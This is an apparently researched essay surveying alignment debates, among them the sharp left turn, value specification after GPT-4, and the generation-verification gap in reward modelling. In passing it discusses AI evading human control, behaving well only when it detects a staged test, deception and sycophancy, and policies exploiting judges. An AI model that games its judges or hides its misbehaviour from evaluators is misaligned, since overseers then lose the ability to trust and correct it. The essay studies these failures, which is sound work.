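Byrnes argues that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, improved in a similar way because a built-in simulator determined which side had won. Proof checkers can provide similar feedback in formal mathematics. In most fields, which have no such checker, people combine evidence from the world with what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Discernment improves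 with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

An AI system that runs this loop on its own changes the circumstances in which it acts. Its ideas become technologies or plans that give it options that didn't exist during its training, and thinking about those options leads to more ideas. The system's discoveries therefore cause a distribution shift, as the policy's training did in the earlier discussion of reward model flaws, and this shift continues for as long as the loop runs. The system's reasoning still works in the new circumstances because experiments and logic work the same way in any field. But it learned its preferences from a narrower range of cases, and no experiment shows whether they still apply.

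Byrnes illustrates this with a story about an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore, tests them in Africa and finds that they behave as she hoped. When she returns today, their brains are much the same, but they eat ice cream, explore video games and take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. The drives still work as she built them, but they now respond to things that didn't exist when she ran her tests.

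Some new options also raise questions that the designer never settled. Suppose people replace their DNA with a different molecule that makes them immune to cancer. Ev might be pleased because they are still passing on their genes, or horrified because she wanted DNA in particular. She would have built the same humans either way. AI developers could similarly have a system that faces a choice about which they have no definite preference.

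### Opposing a plague that nobody can make

Byrnes sums up the optimists' point by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one. People can have preferences about things that nobody knows how to do, so an AI system that learns those preferences has guidance about actions well beyond its current abilities. When it is unsure, it can ask someone or act cautiously.

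He accepts that such a motive could guide a system through a wide range of situations, but asks whether it would survive as the loop keeps changing the system's options and the concepts it uses. He considers three reasons for expecting things to go well and doubts each.

#### People can keep judging new options

People might take part in every round of the loop. They wouldn't have to foresee anything, because they could judge each new option when it appeared. In the bakery, the system would mention that it could now post reviews, and the owner would tell it not to. This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky, because it supplies the missing correction when U and V diverge. It also matches how most people used AI when Byrnes was writing.

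Byrnes expects it to stop working because developers will build systems that run the whole loop without people. For example, an AI chief executive would be of little use if it couldn't work out new things for itself. People who stayed involved would still have to hear about the options in time and understand them. A system that understands a plan far better than its supervisor can also heavily influence the supervisor's verdict, since it chooses which consequences to mention.

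One of Byrnes's readers replied that this underrates gradual progress, because if each generation of models is only a little more capable than the last, developers can see what went wrong and account for it in the next model's training data or written specification. Byrnes answered that the loop is a separate source of progress from larger models and better training, and that experience with models that lack the loop may not transfer to models that have it.

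Developers could also collect some judgements in advance. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on decisions they don't yet face, such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world if they got the chance. The post warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. The training would also cover only the decisions somebody thinks of.

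#### Good motives might survive

A system might run the loop only on its assigned task. If it is designing proteins, it would look for new ways to design proteins, not new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes doesn't know how developers would ensure this. Soares believes that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes is unsure whether he agrees, and he considers this approach neither safe by default nor doomed.

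He also thinks that obedience wouldn't be enough. Governments deliberately fund research on dangerous viruses, and in his view the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. This weakens the plague example considerably. Almost everyone opposes a super-plague, but some of the same people support work that could cause one, and an obedient AI system would help them with it. A system that tried to talk them out of it would need values based on something other than their current preferences.

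#### Developers can do better than Ev

Evolution gave humans drives that led them to spread their genes in their ancestral environment, but it did not give them the goal of spreading their genes. AI developers may be able to shape a system's goals more directly, inspect its internal workings and supervise it after training. Byrnes thinks such plans have some chance of working. But the goals would have to stay sound through unlimited rounds of new ideas without any later correction, and there is no precedent for that.

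Byrnes mentions one way to avoid the problem, which is to give AI systems human-like social and moral drives and accept whatever they come to want after reflection. People already treat the next generation of humans roughly this way. This approach would mean giving up on predicting the outcome, and he doesn't think current training methods would produce such drives by default.

### Whether human evolution is a guide

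Soares and Yudkowsky both rely heavily on the example of human evolution, which Yudkowsky treats as the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case has a specific explanation that doesn't apply to AI.

Pope compares how fast evolution and individual brains learn. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years of a generation, while evolution makes one. Other animals lose nearly all of that learning at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Pope estimates that even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture stopped so much learning from being wasted. AI developers already put most of their computation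 into training one large model, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. *A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) makes Pope's point by likening current training to a single continuous lifetime.

Pope also rejects the lesson about goals, because each person today learns their values from scratch in the modern world, with a brain much like those of their ancestors. They didn't learn those values in prehistoric surroundings and then move to modern ones. Condom use is therefore evidence that the same learning process gives different results in different surroundings, not that one trained system changes its behaviour when its surroundings change, as Soares predicts for AI.

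Others question whether evolution failed at all. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans haven't died out and that most still want children. But birth rates in most countries are now below replacement, and technology is still changing how people live.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaced it with Ev. He thinks, however, that Pope explains how people come up with ideas and pass them on but not how they select and build on them. Humans kept transforming their surroundings long after culture began, so he doesn't regard the change as a one-off release of wasted learning.

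Pope's objection removes much of the historical evidence for a sharp left turn. It doesn't affect the bakery example or Bushnaq's argument about the training loss, because neither depends on evolution. But without the evidence from human evolution, these describe a way for alignment to fail without showing that it has ever happened on the scale Soares fears. That should lower anyone's confidence in the prediction.

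### What researchers can test now

Pope lists eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven capability advances, such as better ways to divide computation between model size and data. He expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs, and he suggests testing this by picking pairs at random and measuring how much the capability advance weakens the alignment technique. He is less confident about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values.

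Some recent evidence favours his side. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that significantly reduced ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

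Soares expected results like these. He wrote in 2022 that systems would improve on alignment measures before a sharp left turn and that this would create a false sense of security. He also conceded that people who doubt his view may go on doubting it until it is too late. Good results are still some evidence for Pope's view. Suppose someone gives the two views equal odds and thinks steady improvement was 95% likely if Pope is right and 80% likely if Soares is. Seeing the improvement should raise their confidence in Pope's view from 50% to about 54%. A hundred similar benchmarks wouldn't multiply the effect, because both sides expect their results to agree.

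Bushnaq's argument suggests a more informative experiment. Researchers could train a model to have one flaw in its skills, such as the rule about logarithms, and one in its values, such as a goal of making users dependent on it. They could then let the model work for a long time on realistic tasks, learning from the results but not from human feedback, and measure how quickly each flaw fades. If both faded at the same rate, that would be evidence against his claim that only capabilities correct themselves.

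Byrnes maintains that the central dispute is untested because it concerns systems that run his whole loop. In January 2025, he noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. It has since proved several, so at least in mathematics AI can now go well beyond what people already knew. But mathematics is the field where an exact checker can replace discernment, so these proofs don't show that AI can run the loop in economics or law. They are also weak evidence about values, because a proof rarely gives a system new ways to affect people.

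Yudkowsky expects some failures to appear only when a system sees a real chance to defeat its operators, and these may be impossible to test for safely. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity, but a system that recognises that it is fake may behave well for that reason alone. A real opportunity would expose people to the failure the researchers were trying to study.

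## Does a model that can state human values solve the problem of specifying them?

Soares and Yudkowsky ask whether good values would survive in a system that outgrows its training. Developers first need a way to tell the system which outcomes are good. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had come close to providing one. He thought MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than before. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger disagreed. Much of the exchange was about who had claimed what, but it also distinguished some problems that people often confuse.

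### Knowing, scoring and acting

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows why specifying values looked hard. Someone in a wheelchair can't reach their elderly mother, who is trapped in a burning building. They own an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump can't take instructions in English, so they set it to maximise the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they forbid explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

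Each new rule still allows other bad outcomes, because the daughter cares about much more than distance. She doesn't want her mother to be burned or terrified, and she would accept the death of the family dog but not of a bystander. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality". A complete description of the daughter's judgements would be finite but very long.

Suppose an AI system takes the place of the pump and considers two plans. In one, a firefighter leads the mother out by a safe staircase, and in the other the building explodes. The system knows the daughter's values if it contains the information needed to tell that the explosion is worse. It can score outcomes if it rates both plans correctly whenever someone asks. It acts on her values if it chooses the staircase without being asked for a rating.

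People can also have one of these abilities without another. A corrupt judge may know the just verdict but refuse to give it, and a hypocrite may judge others fairly but behave badly. Scoring is much more useful to developers than hidden knowledge because they can feed a score into another program.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could say openly which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an ordinary person, so developers could use its answers as a value function. The daughter could have GPT-4 rate each possible outcome instead of measuring distance. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those ratings, and he was unsure how hard it would be to make another system pursue highly rated outcomes.

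A reader asked Barnett whether he meant that developers should use a model that can state human values as a reward model and train an agent against it. Barnett said this was basically his proposal, though the details would change, and he gave the general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction. But he expected that a human-level specification might have strange faults when a superintelligent system pushed it to extremes, so people would need better ways to supervise such systems.

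Barnett claimed that MIRI had treated obtaining this kind of function as a hard, unsolved problem. In 2016 Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". A later article, which Barnett attributed to Yudkowsky, described a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. It said this function would probably solve the whole problem of identifying values for a superintelligence, and that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for learning it had survived criticism.

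Barnett also thought a usable score weakens the argument from complexity. Writing out every human judgement might take many millions of bits. But if a model already represents a million concepts and one of them is human values, picking it out takes only about 20 bits, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Similarly, a program that asks GPT-4 which outcome is better can be very short, even though GPT-4 is enormous.

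One critic replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program would be short too, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another reader considered this a bad analogy, because the person on the phone would lack context and be much slower than the AI system asking for advice. A language model could avoid both problems by being part of that system and sharing its knowledge, but this doesn't show that the model's judgements are good enough.

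### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences. He compared a model's knowledge of values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but aren't the hard part of building one. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay on wishes, explaining that the burning building story was meant to show how much information human values contain, and wasn't about AI. The amount matters because a superintelligence's preferences would need to include all of that information.

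This reply missed part of Barnett's claim. Barnett had explicitly said that he wasn't accusing MIRI of believing that AI would fail to understand values. And a superintelligence that understands values comes too late to help if it is already dangerous. In a later review of Barnett's post, Martin Randall wrote that in 2007 people thought it was impossible to safely extract approximate human values into a convenient form, because only a superintelligence could do it. By 2023, he wrote, GPT-4 did a decent job and was safe enough to use.

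Bensinger recognised the difference between hidden knowledge and a usable score once Barnett had clarified it, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a score an important part of alignment. Barnett had cited a talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron and floods the room. Bensinger said the story shows how hard it is to rank all possible outcomes so that maximising the ranking completes even a small task without serious side effects, and that the broom's mistake wasn't a failure to understand the word "fill".

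Soares made the most useful objection, arguing that the difficulty lies in finding a concept that is still worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for it. He accepted that a language model could work out what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. He also recalled predicting, a year or more before GPT-4, that models would find ethical questions no harder than others.

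If the Outcome Pump were connected to GPT-4, for example, it would search every possible future and settle on the one that GPT-4 rates highest. GPT-4 would rate the staircase above the explosion, but the highest-rated future of all might be one in which the mother is safe, or one in which she is dead and the description of events is misleading. Ordinary moral questions don't test which of these it would be.

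Soares also doubted that a model would contain the right concept to select. Few people have an explicit idea of what the long-term future should be like, and what they would want from it depends on how they reflect, resolve conflicts between their desires and respond to new ideas. A model will more readily represent similar concepts, such as the values people report or the ones they applaud, so twenty bits could select one of those instead.

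Barnett argued that if ordinary people can't identify what is worth optimising for, then either nobody can or only exceptional people can. Soares answered that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing an AI system to whatever they would conclude after reflection. He thought that subtle errors in a model's imitation of that reflection could grow into large differences in the result.

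### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader of the exchange noticed that the two sides were using "human values" differently. Barnett meant stated values, or what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI meant reflective values, or what people would endorse after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky calls his version coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to work out their disagreements.

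In the fire, the staircase is the better choice under both meanings. They may differ if the only way to save anything of the mother is to freeze her head in the hope that future doctors can revive her. Many people would reject this at once, but some might change their minds after thinking about what makes someone the same person. GPT-4 could report the common reaction, but working out where reflection would lead requires new moral ideas. The same reader thought that coming up with them was about as hard as inventing things in science and engineering, and far beyond GPT-4.

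If the goal is to learn the values people state, their ratings are the target, apart from careless mistakes. Adding raters reduces the noise, and a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons directly measures its success. By this standard, InstructGPT's reward model already did well on familiar kinds of answers.

Ratings are only evidence of people's reflective values, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose someone had collected ratings in Britain in 1800, and most raters approved of sending seven-year-olds to work in cotton mills. A reward model trained on those ratings would give the practice a high score. If the raters would have changed their minds after learning what the work did to children, that score would conflict with their reflective values, and collecting more ratings from 1800 wouldn't correct it.

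Developers can get closer to reflective values by giving raters more time, better information and the strongest arguments on each side. But they can't observe where ideal reflection would end, so they have no held-out answers to test against. There may not be a single end point either, since people who hear the same arguments in a different order might reach different conclusions. The reader who distinguished the two meanings wasn't sure that reflective values were a coherent idea.

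Barnett questioned whether developers need reflective values to avoid disaster. Yudkowsky himself had advised starting with AI systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and had set as his minimum standard an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone. Stated values cover both cases. Another participant replied that even a limited system might help build its successors, which might build others in turn, so if the first system's target were slightly wrong, each generation could optimise harder for that flawed target.

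### Whether preferences are the right target

Both sides assumed that an AI system should learn some ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that the field borrowed its definition of values as preferences from rational choice theory and decision theory, and that preferences leave out much of what values contain. For example, one rater may choose an answer because it is honest, and another may choose it because it is kind. The comparison records the same choice for both, though the two raters would disagree about a kind lie.

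Their criticism also applies to the single scale. Suppose the daughter can save either her father's letters or his violin, and would choose each half the time. The letters with a £20 note are better than the letters alone, so she would choose them 95% of the time. But £20 doesn't settle a choice between letters and a violin, so she would still choose the letters with the note over the violin only half the time.

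No set of scores can reproduce these choices. The two even splits require the letters, the violin and the bundle to have the same score, but then the bundle and the letters would split evenly too. With equal data on all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that she chooses the bundle over the letters 79% of the time, the bundle over the violin 66% of the time, and the letters over the violin 34% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, and the last implies a preference for the violin over the letters that her choices don't show.

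Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) builds on their critique and reviews 94 papers on value alignment. Most of those papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to binary choices. They also warn that replacing human raters with language models and synthetic data could close off other ways for people to contest the values a system learns. Barnett's proposal to ask a model which outcomes are good would be an example of such replacement.

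The review's count shows that researchers often leave their target undefined, but not that preferences are poor evidence about values. A research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes how preferences can stand in for values. For example, developers could treat fairness as a preference for avoiding offensive stereotypes, and explainability as a preference for models that describe how they reach decisions. This makes the values easier to train on, but it can leave out part of what they mean. A bank's AI system might never express a stereotype and still reject qualified applicants from one group more often than equally qualified applicants from another.

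A better reply is that raters can judge answers against an agreed standard instead of by what they like. Developers can ask them which of two answers better meets the standard for a doctor or a teacher, and fit a reward model to their choices in the same way. The standards Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want could therefore still be learnable from comparisons. Accepting their objection would change what raters judge and who sets the standard. The objection would still apply wherever two standards conflict and the reward model has to combine them into one number.

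### What the exchange settled

Both sides are partly right about the history. MIRI distinguished between understanding human values and caring about them before GPT-4 appeared. The summary of Soares's paper on value learning warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. But the passages Barnett collected also describe finding a usable value function as an unsolved problem, so Bensinger's claim that MIRI never considered it important is hard to accept.

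GPT-4 did show that developers could get a usable score for ordinary outcomes before anyone built a superintelligence. How much more optimistic this should make someone depends on how much of the problem's difficulty they had expected to lie in getting such a score. Soares estimated that choosing a good target was under 20% of the problem and that getting an AI system to pursue any chosen target was 80% or more. Randall calculated, not entirely seriously, that Barnett's post addressed half of one item in Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons for pessimism, leaving about 42.5 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

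A year later, Barnett thought he had worded the post carelessly and restated his main point, which was that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had imagined systems that would pursue a badly specified goal to its literal extreme, whereas large language models usually do what their users mean. This is evidence about how models act, so it goes beyond his original claim about scoring. It doesn't show why they act that way or whether they would continue to do so with far more power. What training on a score instils in a model is a separate problem.

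Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their position only slightly. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that training on human data makes an AI system more likely to care about human concepts, but say that this doesn't help much. They compare it to hoping that a million monkeys with typewriters will produce the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is vastly more likely but still hopeless. But the monkeys have never read *Hamlet*, while a language model has learned from an enormous record of what people value. The comparison works only if the odds are still hopeless after this learning, which Barnett's side disputes.

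Better answers to moral questions won't settle this question, because Soares expected models to give good answers all along. When Barnett asked what models would still be unable to do, Soares suggested training one only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that the models then in development would think of deferring to people's reflective values. He considered this only a loose test, since a model could have the idea and still judge poorly what people would conclude. A more direct test would let a strong system search for outcomes that a model rates highly, and then check whether well-informed people agree with the ratings.

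## Is judging an answer simpler than producing one?

Such a test depends on people being able to judge an outcome they could never have found themselves. Millidge's argument from complexity depends on the same assumption, since its premise is that checking is simpler than generating. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. Computer scientists have a precise account of it for some problems, but it isn't obvious how much of that account applies to human preferences.

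### A problem that is easy to check

Six towns, A to F, are joined by seven roads: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, C–E, D–F and E–F. A traveller wants a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every town once. Someone proposes A, B, D, C, E, F and back to A. Checking this route takes six look-ups, one for each leg, and the last one fails because no road joins F to A. The route A, B, D, F, E, C and back to A passes all six checks.

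Finding that route means searching through the possible orders. Six towns have 60 different circular orders, counting a route and its reverse as one, and only one of them works on this map. With six towns, a glance at the map is enough to find it. Twenty towns have about 61 quadrillion orders, but checking a proposed route still takes only 20 look-ups. Some algorithms avoid trying every order, yet the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of towns.

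NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems it can also solve that quickly. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have no fast solution method even though their solutions are easy to check. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle would be one such problem, because a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

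This doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. A small change to a problem can make its solutions hard to check. If the roads have lengths and someone claims to have found the shortest round trip, we can add up the legs to confirm its length, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that no shorter trip exists. Requests for the best possible outcome resemble this problem, while requests for a good enough one resemble finding any round trip. Comparing two routes is still easy, though, and reward models learn from comparisons.

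Both questions about routes also have exact rules for what counts as a right answer, unlike the question "Is this outcome good?" Writing exact rules for that question can be as hard as the original task. Similarly, to prove that a program has no bugs, programmers first have to specify exactly what it should do, which is often about as hard as writing the program.

### Where people find judging easier, and where they don't

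In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that the gap between judging and producing extends well beyond formal problems. For a sport to be worth watching, most spectators must be able to tell who is winning, and playing well must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes. Leike reasons that if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better than companies that didn't.

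Games also show that judging is not always simpler than producing. A scoreboard shows who won a finished match, and counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess. But anyone who could judge chess positions perfectly could also play perfectly, by choosing the legal move that led to the best position. Judging an unfinished game can therefore be as hard as playing it. Many questions about preferences are similar, because the outcomes aren't known yet. A patient comparing two treatment plans, for example, can't see how each would turn out.

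Leike's figures on peer review come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, and separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers who agree may also share the same mistakes. They usually trust the reported results instead of repeating the experiments, which account for many of the 1,000 hours.

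*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to program, though checking that it works takes very little time. But users can only check what they can see, such as whether their photographs appear, so they can't tell whether the company stores their passwords safely.

Leike also lists tasks where judging is harder than producing. People sign their names easily, but telling a real signature from a forgery is difficult. A computer can easily hash a picture of a dog, turning it into a string of characters by a procedure that nobody can practically reverse. Someone who sees only the string can't tell that it came from a picture of a dog. If the producer also shares the picture, anyone can hash it and compare the strings. The difficulty of judging therefore depends partly on what the producer reveals.

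Code from an AI system that may be hostile is hard to judge. Reviewers can't run it to see what happens, since running it might do the damage. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. Leike accepts that rewriting a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

The theorem limits reviewers less than it seems to, because they don't need a method that works on every program. They can reject any program they can't follow and ask for a simpler version. They will reject some good programs this way, and the approach protects them only if they notice when they haven't understood something.

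Judging an answer should also be little or no easier than producing one when there is nothing to search for. Someone who knows that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar uses the same knowledge to state it as to check it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found no gap between the two for one model on a standard set of factual questions. The paper attributes this to the model having already learned those facts well, and argues that a gap exists for other facts. It also cites work on another kind of task, on which models seemed better at generating answers than at verifying them.

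### Why fit a reward model at all?

Most of these examples compare the effort of judging with the effort of producing. For reward models, it also matters whether judging is easier to learn from the same data. Swamy and colleagues approach this by asking why training a policy with a reward model usually produces a better policy than training it directly on people's choices. One direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In principle, developers should lose nothing by skipping the reward model, since it adds no human judgement to the comparisons.

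Swamy and colleagues first make the puzzle exact. Any policy implies a score for each answer, namely the logarithm of the answer's probability. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)),

where π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to A. Direct training looks for the policy that makes people's actual choices most likely under this formula. RLHF looks for the reward r that makes them most likely, and then for the policy that maximises the average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. (The entropy term takes the place of the KL penalty in this simplified version.) That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r.

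Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and people prefer A 80% of the time. Direct training gives A a probability of 80%. The best-fitting reward model has a score gap of log 4, or about 1.39. The policy trained on it makes A four times as likely as B, so A's probability is again 80%. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy, whatever the data, if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores. They prove a similar result with the KL penalty if the policy network can also represent the ideal policy.

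Real training doesn't behave this way. The team trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. Both routes started from the same model, used the same 93,000 or so human comparisons and updated the policy with DPO, so only the training pairs differed. In the route through the reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model ranked best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the difference stayed roughly constant with less preference data. The reward model even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

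Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. One was that the extra examples made training easier, even though they contained no new information. Adding more posts nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate. Another was that reward models benefit more than policies from the variety in human data, which included summaries from many different models. When the team trained everything on summaries from a single model, with GPT-4o picking the winners, the reward model could still improve a policy trained directly on the same data.

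They favour the explanation that the reward is simpler than the policy. In their maze example, a learner can pick up the reward from a few comparisons, because any path that reaches the exit without going through a wall beats any path that doesn't. A policy has to specify which way to turn at every square. A learner that starts with the reward can work out the turns by planning, and needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. Direct training has to search through all policies, including a vast number that aren't best for any simple reward.

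This is compatible with the theorem, which matches every reward to a policy, because converting a reward into a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, and that can be very hard. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probabilities at each step must reflect how good the possible continuations are. This is like judging an unfinished chess game, whereas a reward model scores only finished answers. The explanation also assumes that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Many experiments suggest that they do, though researchers disagree about why.

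### Taking the gap away

If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Judging does seem simpler for ordinary summaries. At picking the best of N summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

Swamy and colleagues removed the gap in difficulty between judging and writing in two ways. First, they made writing simpler by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The reward model then improved the directly trained policy by at most about one percentage point. Second, they made judging harder by scoring each summary on how many words it shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. A reward model has to know the reference to judge by that standard, and a policy that knew the reference could just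 write it out. Here the reward model gave no improvement. Another round of direct training still raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

These results are the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because it could have failed either test. But each test changed more than the gap. Two-word summaries leave little room for 25 samples to differ, so the reward model may have had few distinct summaries to choose from. A reward model that has to guess an arbitrary reference will probably also give poor labels, which would remove its advantage under almost any theory. The study also covers only one kind of writing. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

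### A policy that can judge but not write

Swamy and colleagues also found that a policy's own probabilities ranked unseen pairs less accurately than a reward model with a separate output layer. They took this as further evidence that a policy is harder to learn. Razin and colleagues weaken that part of their argument with the proof and the Hamiltonian cycle experiment mentioned earlier, in which a policy judged routes almost perfectly but never wrote a valid one. This is possible because the policy's score for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has risen, not on how high it is.

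Razin and colleagues blame sensitivity to exact wording instead. In one experiment they trained reward models of both kinds to prefer four sentences agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it. Both kinds learned to rank these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, models with a separate output layer still ranked every pair correctly, but those using the policy's probabilities were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had raised the scores of disagreeing paraphrases above those of agreeing ones.

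The differences were smaller on ordinary datasets, where the team averaged the accuracy of six language models.

| Training data | Test answers | Separate output layer | Policy's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General requests | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General requests | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
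| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General requests and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the last row, both kinds of reward model judged mathematics almost perfectly after training on it, but did little better than guessing on everything else. This is evidence against the idea that judgement generalises on its own.

These results don't refute the main claim of Swamy and colleagues. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why reward models lead to better policies, and suggest that DPO's sensitivity to wording may be another cause. But that sensitivity doesn't obviously explain why reward models lose their advantage on two-word summaries, where the exact words matter at least as much, so that experiment still favours Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Making DPO less sensitive to wording without changing the task would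 help to separate the two causes.

### Agents that act over many steps

Swamy and colleagues predict that reward models will have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison on nine agent tasks, including shopping on a simulated website and household chores in a text-based world. They used the same 8-billion-parameter language model as the policy and as the basis of the reward model.

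The reward model learned from three of the nine tasks. An agent explored many continuations from each point in a task, and the reward model learned to predict the average score that the environment eventually gave them. At test time, the policy attempted each task five times and the reward model chose one attempt. This raised the average score across the nine tasks from 52.7 to 61.5.

Training the policy on a single task improved its score on that task but lowered its scores on the others, while training the reward model on a single task mostly improved scores on the other tasks too. Training the reward model also gave better results when the team equalized the amount of data, both by cutting the reward model's data to about 4,000 examples and by increasing the policy's to about 48,000.

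This supports the claim that judgement is easier to learn and generalises further, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. The reward model's examples included scores for failed attempts, while the policy only imitated successful ones, so the two didn't get the same information from the same number of examples. Training the policy also overwrites some of its existing skills, whereas a reward model only selects among answers the unchanged policy can already produce.

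Transfer sometimes failed badly, too. When the reward model selected attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, that model's score on one group of tool-use tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3. When Xia and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter language model to choose among the five attempts without any reward training, its choices did not help. The average score was 52.1, slightly lower than with no selection.

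The environments in these experiments could measure the agent's success. The reward model therefore learned to predict success at a defined goal, which is part of capability. Its good results don't show that preferences are easy to learn when nobody can define success.

### A gap without an exact check

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, study stories and health advice, for which no exact check exists. They define the gap by what selection achieves. A model writes N answers to a prompt and picks the one it considers best. The gap is the average quality of its picks minus the average quality of a single answer. For two answers, they prove that

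gap = quality diversity × judging skill.

Quality diversity is the average difference in quality between two answers. Judging skill is how far above 50% the model's rate of picking the better answer is, with pairs that differ more in quality counting for more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model picks the better one 75% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

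The formula shows that a gap can disappear if the model's answers all become equally good or equally bad, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. The gap can become negative if the model drifts towards answers that exploit the judge's errors, because the judge then prefers the worse answer more often than not.

Motwani and colleagues found a positive gap in story writing, using GPT-5.2's ratings as the measure of true quality. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters picked stories better than their single drafts, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the larger model. The team then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, adding criteria to the rubric one at a time because policies soon learn to exploit a fixed one. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

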